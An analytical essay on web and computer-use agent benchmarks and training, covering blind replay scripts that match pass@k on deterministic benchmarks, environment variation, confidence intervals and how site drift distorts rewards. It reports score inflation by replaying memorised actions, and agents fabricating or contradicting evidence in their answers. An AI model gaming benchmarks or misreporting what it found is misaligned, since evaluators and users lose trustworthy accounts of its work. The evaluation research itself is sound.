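*WebForge* argues that earlier benchmarks could not be realistic, repeatable and large at the same time. Live sites are realistic but drift, while controlled sites allow repeatable runs but leave out pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. Both kinds of benchmark need a lot of manual work, which limits their size. One benchmark that simulates a company took about 3,000 hours of work for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task.

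The paper claims to resolve the conflict by having AI agents build the websites. One agent plans a task, a second builds a small site for it, and a third fixes faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. A fourth follows the solution in a real browser and rejects the task if the solution doesn't work. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed.

The other benchmarks make it possible to check each part of the argument:

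| Benchmark | Main departure from real use | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Few interruptions or delays | The clock, the host machine and the agent |
| REAL | Fixed data, with no sign-in or bot checks | The hosted copies, the model judge and the agent |
| WebStep | No personalisation, slow loading or outside content | The agent |
| OSWorld-Verified | Mostly short tasks | Outside websites, timing and the agent |
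| OSWorld 2.0 | Imitations in place of live services | Open-web pages, the model judge, the simulated user and the agent |
| TimeWarp | Three sites whose data never change | The agent |
| WebForge | Small sites without a server | The model that compares answers, and the agent |

Realism and repeatability conflict less than the paper suggests. Testers can schedule pop-ups, delays, new messages and even redesigns, as several of these benchmarks do. The conflict is unavoidable only when a task depends on something the tester can't control, such as live flight availability or other people's edits to a shared document. *WebForge* lists both among the things its sites can't reproduce.

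**Repeatability and scale** are also fairly compatible. WebStep has 1,800 tasks because a program generates them by filling in templates, and the fixed seeds that make its catalogues easy to produce also make them repeatable.

**Realism and scale** are harder to combine. About 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* came from a small group of trained annotators, who handled each task from design to scoring code. The team also asked a language model for task ideas, but these came with unrealistic files and shallow workflows of unrelated steps, so the team used them only as a starting point. *WebForge* has many sites partly because they are simple. A generated shop has tens or hundreds of products and keeps the basket in the browser because there is no server.

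*WebForge* cites the Browser Use benchmark, which ranks Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in the same order, as evidence that its results carry over to real websites. Three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The models also don't match exactly, because WebForge tested GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5. A stronger check would be to give the same agents matching tasks on a generated shop and a live one, then compare their success rates and mistakes.

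## Does an environment that repeats exactly give a trustworthy score?

If a self-hosted shopping site resets perfectly between runs, two agents see the same products at the same prices, so changes to the site can't explain a difference between their scores. But a sequence of clicks that found the right product once will then find it every time. A script that replays those clicks without looking at the screen can therefore score as well as a capable model.

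### Why blind replay scores pass@k

D'Oro and colleagues build their blind script by running a source agent k times on each task and storing the actions of one successful run, if there is one. The script later replays those actions in order. Their proof assumes a deterministic environment in which every run of a task starts from the same state.

Suppose the source agent solves task i with probability pᵢ in a single run, and its k runs are independent. All k runs fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the script has a successful run to store with probability

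1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

The script succeeds whenever it has a successful run to replay, because the same actions from the same state produce the same result. Its expected score is therefore the average of this expression over all tasks. That average is also the definition of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

With k = 3 and three tasks of different difficulty, the figures are:

| Chance of success in one run | At least one of three runs succeeds | All three runs succeed |
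|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Average: 0.50 | 0.715 | 0.285 |

The agent averages 0.50 in a single run, while the script averages 0.715 even though it cannot read a price. With 20 runs to copy from, the script would reach about 0.96. As the number of runs, k, grows, the script's expected score approaches 1, provided the agent has some chance of succeeding at every task.

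The last column, which some papers write as pass^k, measures consistency. The agent averages 0.285 on it, but the script still averages 0.715, because in a deterministic environment the script either always succeeds at a task or always fails. Requiring repeated success therefore makes the script look even better next to the agent, and a tester has to change the environment to reveal the script's weakness.

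Pass@k comes from code generation, where a tester can discard the programs that fail and keep one that works. D'Oro and colleagues object to applying it to computer use because a failed run changes the application's state. An agent that buys the wrong kettle twice and the right one on its third try passes under pass@3, even though the two wrong purchases remain.

### The experiment on OSWorld and MobileWorld

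D'Oro and colleagues tested the script on OSWorld, on a set of phone tasks called MobileWorld, and on their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which changes the environment between runs.

| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success rate | Blind script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld, 96 of 201 tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

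The OSWorld scores are effectively tied, since the half-point difference is about two tasks out of 369. On MobileWorld the script led by 8.8 points, but the team had left out 105 tasks: 40 needed outside services the team had no credentials for, 57 used chat and social apps whose servers were unstable on its machines, and 8 were shopping tasks that failed in every run of every model. Leaving these out probably favours replay, because the remaining tasks are the ones that ran dependably.

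The paper doesn't report k or confidence intervals, so these scores don't test the formula directly. A tie on OSWorld could mean that the script was copied from one run per task, or that it was copied from several runs and some replays failed. For example, if pass@k were 79% and nine in ten replays worked, the script would score 71%. Some replays probably did fail, because OSWorld still has tasks on public websites.

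The experiment shows that a static benchmark's score alone doesn't reveal whether an agent read the screen or remembered the answer. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it on the benchmark's tasks, or on traces of other agents completing them, without making it better at using software. D'Oro and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the script copied its actions from Claude and the result doesn't show that Claude had memorised them.

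Game researchers had the same problem with Atari. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the standard platform for testing agents on Atari games was fully deterministic, so an agent could score highly by memorising a good sequence of moves. They recommended "sticky actions", where the platform sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. In tests with *Dopamine* (2018), a framework for training game-playing agents, sticky actions usually lowered scores but did not change which of two learning methods scored higher.

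Sticky actions would work badly in a shopping task, because repeating a click on "Place order" could buy the item twice. D'Oro and colleagues instead vary what the agent finds on the screen and don't alter its actions.

### How DigiWorld varies its tasks

DigiWorld consists of 15 Android apps that the team built, including a bank, a shop and an email program. Its 387 scenarios are mostly templates, such as sending a certain amount to a certain person. The test software can vary four things independently:

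- **Task details**, such as the amount and the recipient.
- **Data**, using about ten databases per app with different contacts, messages or past purchases.
- **Appearance**, using about ten themes per app with different colours, fonts and spacing.
- **Starting screen**, using about ten per app, so the agent may begin on the home page or in the settings.

Together these give more than 3.2 million configurations. Random combinations can easily produce a broken task, such as sending $200 from an account that holds $50. Before testing any agent, the software therefore confirms that the people and items in a task exist in the chosen database, that the task is possible with that data, and that the starting state doesn't already satisfy the verifier. In a 2026 talk about the work, lead author D'Oro compares this system to a compiler, which rejects a faulty program before anyone runs it.

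The team calls the configurations that pass "verified", meaning that their data allow the task. It doesn't mean that a person has completed the task in that configuration. The task could still be impossible if, for example, a theme hides a necessary button.

The script succeeded at few DigiWorld tasks, mostly simple navigation such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place. It failed almost completely at tasks that depend on the data, such as filtering or searching.

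In *DeltaReplay*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse on 22 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that randomizes names, dates and amounts. For each task, they took a successful run with different values and replayed it unchanged. This solved 2 tasks (9.1%), while an agent without recordings solved 14 (63.6%). Their own system solved 19 (86.4%). It compares each recorded step with the current screen, replaces old values with new ones and hands the other steps to the agent.

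The sample is small, with one run per task and a model as judge. Even so, the results suggest that new values are more likely to make a blind script fail than an agent that reuses a saved route and adapts it. Changing the screen size has the same limitation. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) recorded OSWorld tasks at 1920 × 1080 and repeated them at 1600 × 900, so that copied coordinates would miss. Its software found each target by matching a saved picture against the new screen. It completed tasks about as reliably as a method that puts the old run in the model's prompt, and it reduced median token use by more than 90%.

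Remembering a procedure is useful in an office where people fill in the same form every week. But to measure general skill, a benchmark also needs apps and kinds of task the agent hasn't practised.

Varying one factor at a time can show what affects an agent's success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, changing only the theme moved the rate up or down by an average of 16 points, and changing only the starting screen moved it by 14. Chance contributes to both figures, since even if the true success rate were 50% under two themes, the results of 20 runs with each would differ by 12.5 points on average. In calibrating their simulations, D'Oro and colleagues attribute almost all the variation between configurations of the same scenario to chance, and put the real spread at about 5 points. The evidence that changing the theme alone affects Claude's success rate is therefore weaker than the 16-point average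 suggests.

### How uncertain is a score?

A score on a varied benchmark depends on which tasks and configurations the testers drew and on randomness in the agent's choices. D'Oro and colleagues therefore propose a way to calculate 95% confidence intervals that account for all three. If testers repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score.

For a single configuration, the usual (Wald) interval is

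p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R),

where R is the number of runs and p̂ is the share that succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of three, this gives 100% ± 0, as if three runs had removed all doubt. D'Oro and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96, it has

- a centre of (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R), and
- a half-width of z/(1 + z²/R) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²).

For three successes out of three, the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. In simulations with three runs per configuration, the Wald interval contained the true success rate 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

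For the score on the whole benchmark, they use a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results:

1. Within each app, draw scenarios at random from those tested. The same scenario may come up more than once.
2. Within each drawn scenario, redraw the task details, data, themes and starting screens.
3. Within each configuration, redraw the runs.
4. Calculate each app's average success rate, then average across the apps.

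After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

In another simulation, of a benchmark with eight scenarios per app, intervals based on redrawing only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the scenarios too raised it to 95%. If the eight scenarios happened to be easy, more runs of them would give a narrower interval around a score that was too high.

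The method keeps the same 15 apps throughout, so its intervals apply only to those apps and don't show how an agent would do on others. On DigiWorld, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped widely, so the test could not rank them. GPT-5.4 was clearly behind both.

### Why repeated runs of the same task differ

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) measured how much results vary when the task stays the same. One of the agents tested, Agent S3 running GPT-5, solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of tasks in some runs but not others, so a single run of any of those tasks could have ended in success or failure.

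A steady average can hide such changes. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of two evaluations on the same 278 tasks, yet 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time. Of these, 24 went from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Sonnet model attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. A single successful trace therefore doesn't show whether the model passes that task consistently or only sometimes.

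To find out why results vary, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the suspected causes and ran tasks three times under each condition. The table shows the share of OSWorld tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

| Condition (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Changed desktop settings | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
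| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

The team tested the effect of random model output on three smaller models by always selecting the most probable output and using software that gives the same output regardless of other requests on the server. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

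Repeated runs still differed under these settings. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of individual runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks every time. If the agent and the environment had been deterministic, the two figures would have been equal. Either OSWorld's screens varied between runs, perhaps because a window opened late, or some randomness remained in the agent's software. The replay formula is therefore only approximate for a benchmark like OSWorld.

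The team also gave the same three models a written plan and reused it in every run. This brought Qwen back to 21.9%, close to its original score. OpenCUA reached 18.8%, little better than with fixed output alone, and UI-TARS fell back to 16.9%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested environment noise by changing the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. They compared three runs on the ordinary desktop with a set of one ordinary run and two on changed desktops. Only Claude's drop of 5.5 points was statistically significant. The paper calls all the changes cosmetic, but a new time zone can change the date, which could matter for a task with a deadline, such as ordering a kettle to arrive by Friday.

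Some of OSWorld's instructions are ambiguous. A request to make Times New Roman the default font could apply to the open document or to all future ones, but the checker accepts only the second reading. GPT-5 rewrote the 361 instructions with access to the grading code, and the team corrected 25 of them by hand. With the new instructions, GPT-5's own consistent success rate rose by 12.2 points and Claude's by 6.1.

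Some of this improvement comes from working around faults in the benchmark. One task asks for five addresses, but its checker accepts exactly three. The rewritten instruction asks for three, and the agents went from zero successes in three runs to three. The original request wasn't ambiguous, so clearer wording would probably help less in ordinary use than these scores suggest.

The retries gave agents even more help because the feedback came from a simulated user who knew what the checker required. Even the plain message was a reliable signal that the agent had failed, whereas a real user might not notice the failure.

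An agent may choose a dependable method in one run and a fragile one in the next. The team had a model compare successful and failed runs and write a plan for later ones. Two rounds of this, starting from the clearer instructions, raised GPT-5 from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude became less consistent after the first round and then mostly recovered. The team suspects that Claude's plans were incomplete because the software that described its runs missed changes it had made through code.

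For GPT-5, clearer instructions had a larger effect than changes to the desktop. The tests of random output used weaker models, so they don't show how much of GPT-5's inconsistency comes from sampling.

### When to repeat a state and when to vary it

An investigator who wants to know why an agent mistakenly chose a £39.99 kettle needs the exact page it saw, because a new price or layout might remove the cause of the mistake. Testing whether the agent can shop requires many different catalogues, since it may have succeeded on the first one only because the cheapest kettle happened to be at the top. A benchmark can meet both needs by offering several fixed states for each task.

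A seeded generator can meet both. It is a program that builds the shop's catalogue, layout and starting page from a number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same shop. A tester could draw 200 seeds, run the agent once on each shop, and save the seed with every trace. If run 137 fails, the tester can enter its seed to rebuild the same shop for debugging. If a second agent gets the same 200 seeds, a difference in scores can't come from one agent having drawn easier shops.

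WebStep's generator already uses seeds, but each task always uses the same seed. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the public release will include every seed and a correct sequence of actions for each task. These help others check results, but they also give a blind script everything it needs to complete the tasks. To test general skill, the tester should draw new seeds after the developers have finished training the agent, then publish them after the test so that others can check the results.

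As with a snapshot, the tester also has to save the software versions, the clock setting and any random numbers that determine events during the run, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots lacked. The trace is still the only record of what the agent did, because the seed doesn't fix the model's output.

A generator also varies only what its designers included. *WebForge* warns that if they left out pop-ups and delays, an agent will look more robust than it is. Testing the agent on a million different shopping catalogues would not correct this.

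## What does drift do to training?

Training an agent takes far more runs than testing one. Kar and colleagues collect 1,024 runs for each update to their model, which is more than the number of tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark.

- In **imitation learning**, a capable agent or a person completes tasks, and the developers train a new model to predict each recorded action from the screens and actions that came before it.
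- In **reinforcement learning**, the new model attempts the tasks itself. A verifier gives each run a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training software makes the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely.

Many developers train agents first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Drift harms imitation by leaving the model with examples of pages that no longer exist, and it harms reinforcement learning by changing rewards for reasons unrelated to the agent.

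### Old traces as examples

One training example from the kettle task might pair a screenshot of the results page with a click on the capacity filter. If the shop later moves the filter, the example is still correct for the old page, but a model trained on many old pages may learn where things usually were and look for the filter there. In the TimeWarp experiments, training an agent on only the oldest design of three websites halved its success on a newer design.

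Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train web agents by imitation in *Fara-1.5*. Their training data grew over two generations of the project to about 1.57 million steps by May 2026, so the pages in it come from many different dates.

Drift also affects which runs enter the collection. Kar and colleagues gathered 51,700 successful traces for their imitation stage and discarded the failures, some of which came from timeouts or from tasks whose criteria had changed. Discarding failures keeps out bad examples, but it also removes runs that ended because of an interruption, so the model sees fewer interruptions in training than it will encounter in use. The team suggests adding traces in which an agent recovers from an error.

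### How a blocked website changes the reward

A common form of reinforcement learning for agents is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each run's reward with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Here Rᵢ is the reward of run i, R̄ is the group's average reward, and Aᵢ is the run's advantage. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

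Suppose an agent attempts the kettle task four times. It works equally well each time, but the shop blocks it in two of the runs:

| Run | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reported the right kettle | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | The agent reported the right kettle | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | The agent searched and filtered correctly, then met a CAPTCHA | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | The agent searched and filtered correctly, then met a CAPTCHA | 0 | −0.5 |

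Training now discourages what the agent did in runs 3 and 4, although the agent made no mistake. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. It applies a run's advantage to every step of the run, including the search that worked.

If all four runs took the same steps before the CAPTCHA, the penalties for those steps roughly cancel the rewards. The damage is to steps that differed between runs. For example, if the agent happened to open products in new tabs only in runs 3 and 4, the update discourages new tabs.

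Such errors tend to average out over many groups if the blocks are random, though training then needs more runs. The errors persist if blocking depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that opens six product pages to check delivery dates sends more requests than one that opens a single page, so the shop may block it more often, and training would then favour the agent that checks less.

### Why the runs in a group need the same starting state

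The group average estimates how well the agent normally does from a given starting state. Other methods train a second model to make this estimate, while GRPO gets it from the other runs in the group.

Let bᵢ be the average reward the agent would get if it repeated run i many times from the same state. The advantage then has two parts:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − bᵢ) + (bᵢ − R̄)

The first part measures whether the run went better or worse than usual from that state. The second part measures whether the state was easier or harder than the group's average result suggests. When every run starts from the same state, all the bᵢ are equal and R̄ estimates them, so the second part is close to zero in a large group.

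Now suppose the shop had flagged the network address for runs 3 and 4 before they began. The first screenshots look the same, but the hidden state differs. The agent always succeeds on the open site, so b₁ and b₂ are 1, and it cannot succeed from the flagged address, so b₃ and b₄ are 0. The first part is zero in all four runs, and the +0.5 and −0.5 come entirely from the shop.

Resetting a desktop makes the starting states similar but not identical. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports that the first screenshots after clean resets one minute apart differ, for example in the clock, notifications and web content. When the testers ran each task three times, 11.8% to 20.4% of the tasks, depending on the model, received both a zero and a positive score. The model's random choices probably account for some of these score differences.

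### How often websites cause the failure

In a sample of 100 test runs on Online-Mind2Web, *BrowserForge* (2026) found nine in which the agent noticed that the site had blocked it. The model judge counted all nine as the agent's failures. Only 11 of the 100 runs ended cleanly, so blocking accounted for about one failure in ten. *RMSWeb* (2026) reports that access problems and technical obstructions made up almost the same share of the failures in its training data, 9.98%. Both figures would probably differ on another network or set of sites.

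Training can also increase blocking. The supplement to *WebGym*, a project that trains agents on live websites, reports that the share of blocked runs rose during training because some sites block a server that sends frequent requests. Blocking can hide an agent's progress. If blocked runs earn no reward, and an agent's success rate on open sites rises from 40% to 44% while the share of blocked runs rises from 2% to 12%, its average reward falls slightly, from 0.392 to 0.387.

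*RiskWebWorld* (2026), which trains agents on tasks in e-commerce risk management, attributes the unsteady rise in average reward to network problems and slow pages. That is plausible, but random choices by the agent would also make the reward rise unevenly.

Keeping only groups of runs that contain both successes and failures is a common way to save computation, but it can make the problem worse. Some developers, including Kar and colleagues, filter this way because when every run in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose an agent has fully mastered a task, but the site blocks each run with probability 0.1. The filter would drop every group if there were no blocks, but with them, a group of four is mixed with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or about 34%, and blocks cause all the failures in the groups it keeps.

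To prevent this, Kar and colleagues let their model judge label a run "website failure" as well as "correct" or "incorrect", and they discard the "website failure" runs. In the kettle example, this leaves two runs, each with a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, which is right because the agent had nothing to learn.

The judge may use the label only if the agent was making reasonable progress before the problem. This matters because an agent can respond to a block well or badly. In *RMSWeb*, two runs about care insurance in Toyonaka, Japan, reached the same blocked search page. One agent went directly to the city's official website, while the other queried the blocked search engine again. Discarding both runs would remove a useful lesson about how to respond to a block.

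### Training on live websites

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) deals with blocked runs by learning only from successes, giving actions in successful runs full weight and those in failed runs zero weight. In the kettle example, the agent learns from runs 1 and 2 but not from runs 3 and 4. The disadvantage is that it also learns nothing from real mistakes, such as reporting the £39.99 kettle. The team expects that learning from failures would improve results, but left it out because training was more stable without it.

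A model also identifies sites that block the agent, and the software avoids them in later rounds. This avoids wasted runs, but the agent gets less practice on heavily protected sites.

WebGym's training set contains 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks. Each test task uses a different live website that does not appear in training. The 42.9% is the highest score reached during training, so it is probably slightly higher than the same model would score on new tasks.

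The variety of sites mattered too. With half the subject areas removed from training, the best score was 31.0%. Training on all the areas with the same settings gave 34.5%.

Yang and colleagues do use GRPO on live websites. A failed run normally gets a reward of 0, which gives it a negative advantage when other runs in its group succeed, so website problems matter more than in WebGym. The team removed little-known and unstable sites from its tasks, and its browser software retries failed page loads and records whether the site or the model caused a failure. Their 4-billion-parameter model completed 67.0% of Online-Mind2Web after imitating 412 traces and practising on about 2,200 tasks.

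**Fara-1.5** uses live sites only to collect traces for imitation. An agent based on GPT-5.4 attempts tasks that a language model has written for each site, and a trace enters the training data only if it passes three checks:

1. **Correctness.** The Universal Verifier, a model judge, scores the steps against a list of criteria for the task. The trace needs at least 0.8 out of 1.
2. **Efficiency.** Another model judge looks for loops and unnecessary actions. The trace needs at least 4 out of 5.
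3. **Critical points.** The agent must have asked the user before taking an irreversible step without permission or filling in missing personal details.

A run that ends at a CAPTCHA will usually fail the first check and be dropped from the data, so its actions are not penalized. The second check may also remove some runs in which the agent recovered from a problem, because reloading a slow page several times can look like a loop. All three checks use only the recorded trace, so a trace that passes will not fail later when the website changes.

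On live sites, the software stops and discards runs that would create an account, complete a purchase or send a message. Awadallah and colleagues therefore built six self-hosted applications, including an email program, a calendar and a marketplace, where agents can practise these actions and the database resets after each run. Traces from these applications make up 12.8% of the training data, and traces from the live web 60%. Fara-1.5-9B, the resulting model with 9 billion parameters, completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web.

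### Training on cached and generated websites

Besides its 15,600 cached environments, Weblica has more than 2,500 small websites that a coding agent generated. Serving sites locally cut the time from an action to the next screenshot from about 1.5 seconds to between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, and made training as a whole 30–40% faster.

Kar and colleagues trained one version of their model on cached sites and another on generated sites. They then tested both on live websites with two benchmarks, DeepShop, which consists of shopping tasks, and WebTailBench, which covers less common kinds of task.

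| Success rate on live sites (%) | Base model | Cached sites only | Generated sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepShop | 24.1 | 35.8 | 34.2 |
| WebTailBench | 21.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 |

Training on either kind of site led to clear gains. Generated sites gave better results on two of the three benchmarks, although there were far fewer generated sites than cached ones. One likely reason is that generated sites can store changes, so an agent can practise filling a basket or editing a profile. The cached sites' small lead on DeepShop could be chance, since the score of the model trained on generated sites varied by about 1.7 points between repetitions.

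The paper's main scores, including 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, match the last column on all three benchmarks. The paper describes a training set of 10,000 tasks from each kind of environment, but reports that early attempts to mix the two brought no further improvement. The 39.2% is therefore evidence for the generated sites, and the 35.3% is the better measure of what the recordings can do.

Some of the improvement over the base model also came from the imitation stage, but Kar and colleagues report that reinforcement learning added more at all three model sizes they tried.

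### Training on recreated applications

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, gives an agent a running application and asks it to build a working copy. The agent has to click through the original to find out what it does, write code, run the copy and compare the two. To copy a kettle shop's website, for example, it would need to discover how the capacity filter behaves and program one that does the same.

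Automatic tests then check the copy. Before using the tests in the benchmark, the team runs them on the original application and removes any that give unstable results, so an agent should rarely lose marks because the original behaved differently on another day.

The team kept 7,000 high-scoring traces from each of five platforms (Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web) and trained two models to imitate all 35,000. Scores on five other benchmarks of coding and computer use rose by up to 17.9 points. The team measured these gains from the first version of each model that it tested during training. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

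None of the five benchmarks tests agents on public websites that change. The applications in the project's own benchmark also change little. That benchmark excludes applications whose main functions need a login or a remote service. Its websites are fixed copies, and its Android apps don't request internet access. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how an agent would handle an online shop whose stock changes during a run.

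### Does training on frozen sites carry over to changing ones?

The live-web scores show that some of it does:

| Model | Where it practised or got its traces | Live-web test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGym, 8B | Live sites | 1,167 tasks on new sites | 26.2 | 42.9 |
| OpenWebRL, 4B | Live sites | Online-Mind2Web | – | 67.0 |
| Fara-1.5-9B | Mostly live sites | Online-Mind2Web | – | 63.4 |
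| Weblica, 8B | Generated sites, after imitation | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6 | 39.2 |
| Replica experiment, 9B | Replicas of four sites | The four live sites | 73.4 | 83.4 |

The large gap between Weblica and the two highest scores on Online-Mind2Web does not show that live training is better. The agents were built on different base models and learned from different teachers. OpenWebRL's agent also receives a text description of how the page changed after each action, while Weblica's receives only the screenshot and the address. For Fara-1.5, the testers updated tasks with old dates and reran those that a site had blocked, which Kar and colleagues did not do.

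Weblica's own figures allow a fairer comparison. Training raised success by 13.7 points on new generated sites (from 56.9% to 70.6%) and by an average of 10.8 points on the three live benchmarks (from 24.8% to 35.6%), so the gain was only a little smaller on sites that can change.

The replica experiment is a more direct test. Awadallah and colleagues built working copies of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained one model on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, and another on the same data plus traces from the copies. On the live versions of the four sites, the second model scored 5 points higher on Allrecipes, 12.5 on Apple, 13.5 on Hugging Face and 9.8 on GitHub, even though the live sites had advertisements, delays and different layouts.

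However, the second model also had more training data. The team could have measured how much the copies themselves contributed by giving the first model an equal number of extra traces from copies of other sites.

These tests show that agents can learn skills on a frozen site and use them on a live one. They don't show how long the skills last as sites change, because each team tested its models on the live web during a single period. A developer could find out by training one model on live sites and another on copies of the same sites made that week, then testing both again six and twelve months later.

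### How much identical training runs differ

A comparison like that needs several trained models of each kind, because training can vary a great deal even when the environment does not. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) used imitations of five websites, with a frozen clock and a byte-identical start for every run. They trained Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter agent, to correct one specific mistake on each of four sites.

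On the imitation of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the "Remote" filter because it treated the filter as already on. The researchers repeated the training five times with different random seeds, then tested each model on 21 new screens that called for a corrective action, usually that click. The five models took the corrective action on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens. In another test, the researchers trained the model twice with identical settings and got 5% and then 86%.

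In an earlier draft, the researchers found that the agent clicked correctly on none of 14 screens, and they concluded that training could not fix the mistake. They withdrew that claim after repeating the training. Teaching the agent to stop after placing an order was much more reliable, averaging 97% across five trained models.

To find out why results varied, researchers collected three separate batches of training runs for each of three sites and trained eight models on each batch. On Indeed, 48% of the variance came from which batch the model learned from, about 10% came from the random seed, and about 34% was unexplained. The 48% is a rough estimate because there were only three batches per site. The environment was the same for every batch, so the batches differed because the agent had acted differently and some contained more useful examples. On a live site, changes to its pages would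 add to those differences.

Even the software that runs the model can change a result. In one test of two identical setups, the first succeeded in all five runs and the second in none of its five. The cause was a server that reloaded the model before each run, and the results became stable once the researchers kept the model loaded.

If two training methods are compared using one model from each, and results vary as much as they did on Indeed, the better method can easily look worse. Sahu and Pandey calculate that a true improvement of 7.7 points would appear as a decline 33% to 44% of the time.

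That calculation probably overstates the risk for large benchmarks, which average over hundreds of tasks instead of measuring one correction on 21 screens. Bai and colleagues trained twice on WebGym with the same settings, and the two models' peak scores were within about a point of each other, though two models are too few to measure the variation well. The 3.9-point gap between Weblica's cached and generated sites on Online-Mind2Web could still be partly due to chance in training, and retesting the same two models would not show whether it was.

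## Can a verdict on a run be checked after the page has changed?

Suppose a model judge passed a run in March in which the agent reported a kettle at £24.99. In October a tester doubts the verdict, but the shop no longer sells the kettle. The tester can't check March's price against today's prices, just as they couldn't judge a new run against an outdated reference answer, so they have only the run's trace to check.

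### What a trace can settle

A trace is good evidence of what the agent did and what appeared on its screen, but poor evidence of anything the agent never looked at.

| Claim about the kettle run | Can the trace settle it? |
|---|---|
| The agent reported £24.99, but the page showed £29.99 | Yes, if a screenshot includes the price |
| The agent never set the capacity filter | Yes, from the actions |
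| A cheaper kettle was on a results page the agent never opened | No |
| The kettle would have arrived by Friday | No, only that the page promised it |
| The shop received an order | No, only that it displayed a confirmation |

Sorting can partly make up for results pages the agent didn't open. If the agent sorted by price and a screenshot shows the top of the list, a reader can infer that later pages held only more expensive kettles. The inference fails if the shop put an advertised product first, or if the filter hid a cheap kettle because the shop had forgotten to enter its capacity.

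Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, the Microsoft model judge that screened Fara-1.5's training traces, sorts an agent's claims into categories. Four of them bear on old traces:

| Category | Example from a kettle run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the screenshots show something else | The page says £29.99 and the agent reports £24.99 | Failure |
| Fabrication: nothing in the trace supports the claim | The agent mentions a two-year guarantee that no page showed | Failure |
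| Omission: the agent did not look at everything it needed to | The agent reads one of four unsorted results pages | Failure |
| Supported inference from absence: the agent looked in the relevant places and found nothing | No page offers gift wrapping, and the agent reports that there is none | Success |

A contradiction is the easiest finding to confirm later because the trace contains both the claim and the evidence against it. A finding of fabrication depends on how complete the record is. A detail that seems invented, such as a guarantee, may have appeared between two screenshots or in page text that the agent received but the trace did not keep.

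An agent's answer may be right even if its search was incomplete. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent asked for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, which checked the Central Division but not the Pacific. The top team may still have been in the Central Division, and anyone can check this in old league tables. Few shops publish their old prices, so if an agent skipped some shops when looking for the cheapest kettle, it may never be possible to check whether its answer was right.

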